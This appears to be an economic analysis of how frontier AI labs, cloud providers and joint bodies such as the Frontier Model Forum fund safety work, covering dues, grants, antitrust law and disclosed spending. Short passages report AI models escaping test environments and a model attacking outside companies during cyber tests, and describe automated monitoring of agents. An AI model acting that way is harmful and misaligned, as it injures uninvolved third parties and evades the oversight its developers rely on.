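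A member must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all qualify, so they all pay. The rule excludes most of the labs' other suppliers, including contractors such as Mercor and Irregular. Nvidia has no seat on the board, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft design chips for their own data centres.

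The annual report lists nine issue briefs and four technical reports, on subjects including biological risk, model security and outside testing. Anyone can read these, so they give a lab little reason to join. Members also signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, under which they tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attacks on those models and dangerous capabilities. Companies outside the agreement have no right to these warnings, which gives them a reason to pay to join.

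The incidents of 2026 cast some doubt on how much the agreement achieves. If OpenAI had passed on the first signs of trouble its staff saw in late May, Anthropic might have begun searching its own records two months earlier. There is no public evidence that OpenAI shared them through the Forum. But members may keep such exchanges private, and the agreement may not cover failures in a lab's own test systems.

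### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Neither the page nor the annual report shows how much of the $12 million came from the companies and how much from the donors. Because the donors gave part of it, the four companies paid less than $3 million each on average.

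Amazon and Meta do not appear among the funders. They joined the Forum seven months after the fund began, and there is no sign that anyone asked them to contribute later. They may therefore not be free riders of the kind in the example, even though they benefit from what the other four firms paid for.

The AI Safety Fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, which began in April 2024, and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. The second group was chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Grants in that round averaged about $473,000, so funding 100 proposals at that level would have cost about $47 million. Many of the proposals may not have merited funding, but a lack of money still seems to be more of a constraint here than it was at the Forum itself.

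The grants, funded by donors as well as companies, have produced tools that any lab can use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, built the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone solve problems in a virus laboratory. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. The Forum says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the virology test, so a lab that paid nothing can use it too.

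Neither the fund nor the Forum is known to have paid for a tool that connects one lab to one supplier, such as monitoring of a lab's model on a cloud platform. A test of virology knowledge, by contrast, works on any model and needs no supplier's cooperation. The money has gone to projects where free-riding is the obstacle, and companies have been left to deal with hold-up in their private contracts.

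The fund also depended on an outside manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum took over and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects. After the two rounds, no more than about $2.8 million can be left, unless the fund raises more.

These grants are cash, but labs also support safety work with free use of their models. OpenAI, for example, gave METR's investigators credits worth about $400,000. Credits can't pay an engineer's salary, and they cost a lab with idle machines less than their face value. If running costs are 40% of the price, $400,000 of credits costs that lab $160,000. If customers are waiting for capacity, the lab loses sales and the cost is close to the full $400,000. Adding credits to cash can make a joint effort look much larger than it is, especially when one lab gives the credits and sets their price.

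### Funds for open-source security

Labs and cloud providers also depend on free software that nobody is obliged to maintain, such as LiteLLM. The best-known example of underfunding in this area is OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. It received about $2,000 a year in donations before researchers revealed Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the library, in April 2014.

Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation recruited a dozen companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Intel, to a common fund. Each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or at least $3.6 million in all. The companies had relied on OpenSSL for years and could have paid earlier, but now each could see the risk and see that the others were paying.

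Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega, a later project of the same foundation, in 2022 with $5 million. One part pays for security work at the most important open-source projects, and another searches for flaws across thousands of smaller ones. Cloud providers have strong reasons to pay because they run this software and sell services built on it.

A general fund that starts with the most widely used projects can easily miss a young AI tool. A grant also might not have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM, which used a key that no one had cancelled.

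### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Adobe, Cisco, Cloudflare, Databricks, Hugging Face, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce, Thinking Machines Lab and almost two dozen others as founding members. The alliance aims to give people who defend computer systems advanced, open AI tools that they can control.

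Hugging Face's reliance on an open model during the attack supported the alliance's case. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, are not members. They probably see little to gain from an alliance founded on the complaint that too much of AI security is closed, and they sell their own strongest security tools under restrictions.

Members take on no binding duties, and no budget is public, so the alliance isn't a pooled fund like the Forum's dues. It is closer to a case the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965, in which one member gains so much that it will pay alone. If one of the five firms gained 13 from the tool that costs 12, it would build it, and the other four could use it free.

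Nvidia could have reason to fund shared safety tools even if other firms don't contribute. Companies that run open models often run them on its chips, so each useful open tool helps its sales. But its funding would solve the free-riding problem only for the tools it wants. Nvidia has less reason to pay for a monitoring system that makes it easy to move a model to Amazon's Trainium chips, and no particular reason to pay for one that works only with Claude.

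### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been holding working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

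The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to people familiar with the plan cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December, no reliable public source had confirmed that it had opened.

The fullest account of SAFA's tasks comes from 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's report. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific practices, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does some of that testing now, and some members of the group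 think it has too few resources.

The cost of a jointly funded safety body will depend largely on whether it writes standards or tests models. A small staff can write standards, as the Frontier Model Forum does on $3 million a year. Testing every frontier model takes specialists, secure machines and a lot of computing power, and the tests must be finished before each release.

None of these accounts gives a budget or explains how the founders would share it. FINRA can collect more than $1 billion a year from brokers because American law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join, so a broker that dislikes a ruling or a fee can't simply leave. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. A lab could leave a voluntary body when a test went badly, unless customers, insurers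 or governments insisted on the body's approval.

The labs initially wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan reports that a draft White House order for one failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and says the White House told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry first.

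Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, and the cost of an assessment is one reason to take this seriously. A cost of $5 million per model, for example, would be negligible for a lab with tens of billions of dollars in revenue but would take half the money of a start-up with $10 million in funding.

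Zuckerberg objects that labs already have strong natural incentives to develop AI at a safe pace without coordinating. That is partly true of harms to a lab's own customers, who can leave, but much less true of harms to outsiders, such as the companies that Claude attacked from Irregular's test environments, which had no contract with Anthropic.

Under a parallel White House accord, each company pays its own costs. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials met on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. No company can free-ride on another's auditor, but the six will pay for overlapping work, and each auditor will depend on the client it inspects.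 The companies will also have to choose their auditors before SAFA is likely to have accredited any.

Nvidia and Meta signed the accord after their chief executives opposed the earlier government plan. They may therefore object to a regulator, or to one their rivals designed, rather than to paying for safety checks.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so it could limit what a joint safety body may do. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let frontier labs coordinate on safety standards, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", an effort by leading firms to keep out competitors.

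Unlike Amodei, Sam Altman has said that the leading labs must set up a safety standards body even without the American government's support, etnet reports. That position makes sense only if he thinks the law already permits such a body.

American law supports Altman's view on some kinds of cooperation and Amodei's on others. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

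Congress has also reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit over it, instead of the usual triple damages. In 2004 Congress extended this limit to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. SAFA might qualify by giving outsiders a real say in its decisions, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages.

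Two Supreme Court cases show the antitrust risk. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe work, but the court did not accept the danger of competition as a defense. In 1988 it refused antitrust immunity to makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, who had packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. Developers of open models could make a similar accusation against a standards body run by closed-model labs.

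| Joint activity | Antitrust risk for the companies |
|---|---|
| Paying grants for public safety tests | Very low, whatever the amount |
| Sharing warnings about attacks | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
| Writing a common test standard | Moderate, and lower if rivals can take part |
| Refusing to work with auditors or contractors that lack the body's approval | Higher, because it can shut firms out of a market |
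| Agreeing to delay models or slow development | Highest, because it limits what competitors offer customers |

Amodei's wider proposal to slow the pace of development falls in the bottom row, so his request for a waiver is reasonable. Elon Musk's suggestion that labs test one another's models before release would also need care, because the testers would learn about a rival's unreleased product. Labs would contribute staff time to this scheme instead of dues.

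### Whether the law or weak incentives keep budgets small

The law does not explain the small budgets well. The legal risk of a grant fund depends on what the companies agree to, so a $120 million fund for safety tests would be about as lawful as a $12 million one. The Forum has operated since 2023, and its members signed their information-sharing agreement without any waiver. Companies that depended on OpenSSL faced no legal obstacle to funding it, but they gave it almost nothing until Heartbleed.

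Legal risk could still discourage labs from forming a more ambitious body, even a lawful one. If a lab would gain $5 million a year from a joint standard but sees a 1% chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit over it, its expected loss is $10 million a year, so it stays out. This would affect SAFA's founders more than the Forum's members, because SAFA would accredit auditors and decide which models need testing.

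Weak incentives explain more of the record. If the arithmetic above is right, companies paid equal or nearly equal dues for a body that can limit some of its benefits to members. Four of them paid alongside philanthropists for tests that everyone can use. Nvidia leads an alliance whose tools help sell its chips. Open-source funding jumped after a disaster showed every company what it stood to lose.

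A less critical explanation is that coordination is cheap and the Forum doesn't need much money, which its unspent first-year income supports. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern, without necessarily solving the problem. On that view, a larger budget would achieve little unless the Forum could also make its members do things they otherwise wouldn't.

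## What labs and suppliers disclose about safety spending

Anthropic is the only large lab known to have published a recent figure for how much it devotes to safety. The figure is a share of computing power in a single week, and it doesn't separate tools shared with suppliers from work Anthropic does alone. OpenAI once promised a much larger share and reportedly didn't deliver it. Cloud and data suppliers have published even less than the labs about their safety spending.

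### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how labs divide their computing power. Anthropic gave its own figures for each. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that between 13 and 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety. The share was about 12% for AI-driven R&D.

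Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of what Anthropic counts as safety. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend, interpretability research studies what happens inside them, and evaluation tests what they can do. A lab can do most of this without a supplier's help. Misuse monitoring on a cloud platform probably falls outside the 6%, because filters that check customers' requests run as part of serving customers, not R&D.

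The 6% and 12% figures overlap, so they can't be added. If AI-driven work is part of all AI R&D, it can't have used more than about half of the R&D computing power, since 12% of half is already 6% of the whole. If it used a quarter, about 4% of the computing power for the remaining R&D went to safety.

Anthropic's figure of 6 to 12% is the share of its R&D computing power that goes to safety work, which includes more than monitoring. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes it as the share of all the company's computing resources that goes to "safety monitoring". Anthropic reported its monitoring of AI agents separately. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action that agents take on the company's main internal platform, and about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. Mint doesn't give the cost of this monitoring.

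A single week may also be unrepresentative. If a large training run doubled the computing power used for R&D while safety work stayed the same, safety's share would fall from 6% to 3%. The sample week ended three days before Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and began searching its records for escaped models, so it doesn't include any computing power used for that search.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its percentages conservative and says some safety research depends more on skilled people than on computing power. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. At the $500,000 per engineer assumed earlier, each 1% of staff working on safety would cost about $26.5 million a year.

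Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. Applying the 6% to the $5.93 billion gives about $356 million, or 4% of the total expense. This estimate is good only to an order of magnitude, because it applies a figure from one week in July to the six months before it, and internal use probably includes work unrelated to AI R&D.

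Outsiders can't yet check the percentages. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures, but they may not be able to publish what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A detailed account of how Anthropic divides its computing power could be just as sensitive.

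### What Anthropic told investors

The Indian Express reported in September that Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research spending. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the 2 November amendment to the public prospectus added text on AI safety. Press accounts of the public versions give detailed figures for revenue, computing power and staff, but none for safety spending. A news summary could easily miss such a figure, since the main text of the draft alone ran to 261 pages. Its absence is better established for the draft than for the final prospectus.

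Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports the closest figure in those accounts, a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies. That is more than 16 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised, but it is for economic research, not for preventing misuse or theft.

Anthropic also disclosed costs of safety that wouldn't appear in a safety budget. It delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express. It also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its rules or commercial terms. On revenue of $33.24 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times the rough estimate for safety computing.

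Turning these customers away costs Anthropic much less than the revenue from them, because it has had more demand than it can serve and can give the freed computing power to other customers. Some of the blocked customers may also have broken only commercial terms. The cost of the delayed training run is also hard to estimate, because Anthropic could have used the machines for other work in the meantime.

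A prospectus is written partly to attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks that Anthropic is downplaying its willingness to pay real costs for safety to look like a normal company. If so, a missing safety total is weak evidence of how much Anthropic spends on safety.

The next opportunity for disclosure is Anthropic's reporting as a listed company. Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration took effect on 18 November, so it will have to publish accounts every quarter, though accounting rules don't require a line for safety. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes the company's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Delaware law requires Anthropic to report to its stockholders on that public benefit at least every two years. The report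 doesn't have to include a figure for safety spending, but Anthropic could add one.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to this work over four years.

OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "to date" in 2023, so later growth would not add to the amount. If its computing power doubled every year, that amount would be only 1.25% of what it had in July 2027. The promise also left the timing open. Fortune reported in May 2024 that nobody had settled whether the team would get 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

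According to the same report, which relied on about half a dozen unnamed sources, the team never received close to 20%, and OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power. Sutskever and Leike had left earlier that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

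Five American senators asked OpenAI that July whether it would keep the promise. Sam Altman replied publicly in August that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This commitment was broader than the original purpose of controlling superhuman AI, and could include work such as the filters on ChatGPT. OpenAI is not known to have published how much it has used.

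Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's figure was a promise about all the computing power it had secured, while Anthropic's is a measurement of R&D alone. OpenAI controlled how it divided its computing power, so its case shows that a lab can underdeliver on safety even when no supplier is preventing it from delivering.

### The other labs

OpenAI has no public prospectus that could show its safety spending. It has filed confidentially for a share sale, but Altman has said the sale won't take place this year, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2025, the foundation that controls OpenAI committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but didn't say at the time how much each would get.

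Google DeepMind has given growth rates rather than budgets. Members of its main alignment team wrote in August 2024 that the team had grown by 39% the previous year and by 37% so far that year. Together, those increases nearly doubled the team, but the rates don't show how large it was.

Meta has published the largest total, but it is the least relevant because most of it concerns what people post on Facebook and Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016 and had about 40,000 people working on them. xAI has published a risk framework but no known budget, and its costs now fall within SpaceX's accounts.

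Epoch AI, a research institute, divides spending at Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai into computing power for R&D, other computing power, staff and everything else. The breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch couldn't separate out Anthropic's staff costs. Using projections made late in 2025, Epoch estimated Anthropic's total expenses for that year at $9.7 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus later gave operating expenses of $12.65 billion, about 30% more, probably in part because the projections left out costs such as depreciation. An estimate of a much smaller item, such as safety, could be off by a larger percentage.

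*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead. It uses a Gemini model to classify each lab's research output by title as safety-related or not, then estimates how the safety share changes over time. According to the analysis, Google DeepMind should not be compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, because its data is a list of papers, while theirs consists of posts each company chose for the front page of its website.

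Publication counts also overstate the share of work that a lab is more willing to publish. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 projects concern safety, and it publishes all of those but only 18 of the other 90. Safety would then make up 10 of its 28 publications, or 36%, although it was 10% of its projects.

### What suppliers disclose

No figure has surfaced for what Amazon, Google or Microsoft spends on safety or security for a particular lab, and their accounts are unlikely to contain one. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that Anthropic's two largest cloud contracts, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only inside larger totals. A monitoring tool worth a few million dollars is unlikely to be listed separately when a contract worth more than $100 billion is not.

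The cloud providers publish totals for security as a whole. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft promised to spend $20 billion on cybersecurity over five years and Google promised $10 billion. Microsoft's pledge averages $4 billion a year, but it covers every product and customer, including Windows and Office as well as the Azure systems that OpenAI uses.

Cloud providers disclose few figures that directly concern AI safety research. One small example is Amazon Web Services' 2025 offer of up to £5 million in cloud credits to researchers funded through the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute runs. The credits support outside researchers, not a tool that Amazon shares with a lab.

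Data suppliers and testing contractors are mostly private companies and don't have to publish accounts. Neither Mercor nor Irregular gave a budget for the security measures it announced after its incident. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security spending will become a tiny part of Nvidia's.

### Why the figures don't add up

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
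|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 6% of computing power for AI R&D, in one week | Safety research, including alignment, interpretability and evaluation |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of the computing power secured by then, over four years | A promise, at first for controlling superhuman AI |
| Meta, 2024 | More than $20 billion since 2016 | Safety and security, mostly on its social networks |
| Microsoft, 2021 | $20 billion over five years | Cybersecurity for all its products |
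| Google, 2021 | $10 billion over five years | Cybersecurity in general |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Up to £5 million | Cloud credits for outside researchers |
| Frontier Model Forum, fiscal 2025 | $3 million | Operating revenue of a joint body |

The companies mean different things by safety, and some work serves two purposes. Training a model not to attack real systems, for example, protects outsiders and makes the model more reliable for paying customers. One lab could count all of that training as safety spending and another could count none of it.

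Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a common method for reporting compute use, mainly to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the hours, chip type, model and user. It would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals. Their illustration lists misuse monitoring separately from R&D. Under a system like this, outsiders could see for the first time how much computing power a lab uses to run its filters.

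Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to manipulate. They argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that error is a share of all computing power, the audits would be accurate enough to verify a large slowdown but not to measure safety work of the size Anthropic reports.

Safety work's share of a lab's computing hours can also differ from its share of computing costs, because prices vary. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Suppose a lab uses 80 hours on machines that cost $1 an hour and 20 hours on machines that cost $2, for a total of $120. Six hours of safety work would be 6% of the hours, but it would make up 5% of the bill if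 run on the cheaper machines and 10% if run on the more expensive ones.

Adding a lab's figures to a supplier's can also count the same money twice. If a lab pays a testing contractor $10 million and the contractor spends $3 million of it on isolating its machines, the two sets of accounts would show $13 million of safety spending, though the total spent was only $10 million. But joint work between the companies tends to go uncounted. For example, Amazon would record the pay of its engineers who attacked Fable's safeguards as ordinary payroll.

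### A joint fund as a share of computing costs

Critics of the labs could compare joint safety funds with the labs' spending on computing power. CNN Chile reported that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion from January to September 2026. The AI Safety Fund's $12 million equals about 0.06% of that.

The ratio depends as much on the price and amount of computing power as on the size of the fund. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's expense rose by $14.4 billion from the same months of 2025, which implies an earlier expense of about $4.4 billion. The same $12 million would have been about 0.27% of that, so the share fell by more than three quarters in a year with no change in the dollar amount.

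Many safety tools also don't cost more when labs use more computing power. A test of virology knowledge costs the same to write whether a lab trains its models on 10,000 chips or a million. Other tools, such as filters that check every request, cost more as use grows, but labs pay for those themselves. By the rough estimate above, Anthropic's own safety research used about 30 times the AI Safety Fund's total in six months.

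Williamson's test requires anyone who calls a joint fund too small to name a worthwhile tool that it left unbuilt, and the ratio can't be used to identify one.

### The Gordon-Loeb ceiling

Security economists can judge spending against potential losses instead of total costs. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information. If *v* is the chance of a breach without extra protection and *L* is the loss it would cause, the expected loss is *vL*. The company should choose the amount of extra spending, *z*, that minimizes the sum of *z* and the remaining expected loss.

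The best amount to spend on security depends on how quickly spending reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for that chance, where *v* is the chance with no added spending and *z* is the amount spent. One is *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how well the spending works. Tsoy later used this form for accident costs. The other is *v*^(α*z* + 1). For both, the best amount never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

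At β = 1, an extra dollar saves α*vL*/(α*z* + 1)². The company stops spending when that saving falls to one dollar, so *z* = (√(α*vL*) − 1)/α. The table applies this to an expected loss of $100 million.

| Spending that would halve the risk | Best amount to spend | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| $4 million | $16 million | $20 million |
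| $1 million | $9 million | $10 million |

The best amount to spend on protection is at most 25% of the expected loss when β = 1 and at most about 30% when β = 2. This upper limit approaches 37% as β grows. Spending should be low both when protection hardly works and when it works so well that a little is enough, so a company that spends 9% of its expected loss may be spending the right amount.

Applying the ceiling to a lab requires numbers that no lab publishes. If a lab faced a 2% chance each year of having its model weights stolen, and the theft would cost it $20 billion, its expected loss would be $400 million a year and the ceiling would be about 37% of that, or $147 million. If the theft would also cost outsiders $200 billion, the total expected loss would be $4.4 billion a year. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include harm to outsiders. In that version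 the ceiling applies to the total loss, so it would be about $1.6 billion a year.

A lab that spent $500 million a year on protecting its model weights would then be spending more than three times its own ceiling but less than a third of the wider one. An investor might consider that wasteful, while a regulator might consider it too little. The regulator would still have to show how much risk another dollar would remove, because spending below a ceiling can be either too high or too low.

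The ceiling doesn't hold in every case either. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a formula that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but for which the best amount to spend can reach 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the conditions slightly, he found cases close to 100%. The model also assumes that one company decides alone, so it leaves out hold-up and free-riding. A cloud provider and a lab could each spend the best amount for itself and still not build a shared tool.

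### The International AI Safety Reports

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI risks. About 100 experts worked on it, with the backing of some 30 countries. The first full edition, in January 2025, warned that competition may lead companies to put less time and money into managing risks than they otherwise would.

The February 2026 edition similarly said that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. It added that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, which helps explain why so few spending figures exist.

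In both editions, these findings concern incentives, not measured spending, and the 2025 edition says only that competition "may" have this effect. The experts wrote both editions before Anthropic released its 6% figure, which covers a single week. The figure gives a later edition a starting point, but it can't show whether competition has lowered safety spending. That would take figures from several labs over several years, using a common definition of safety.
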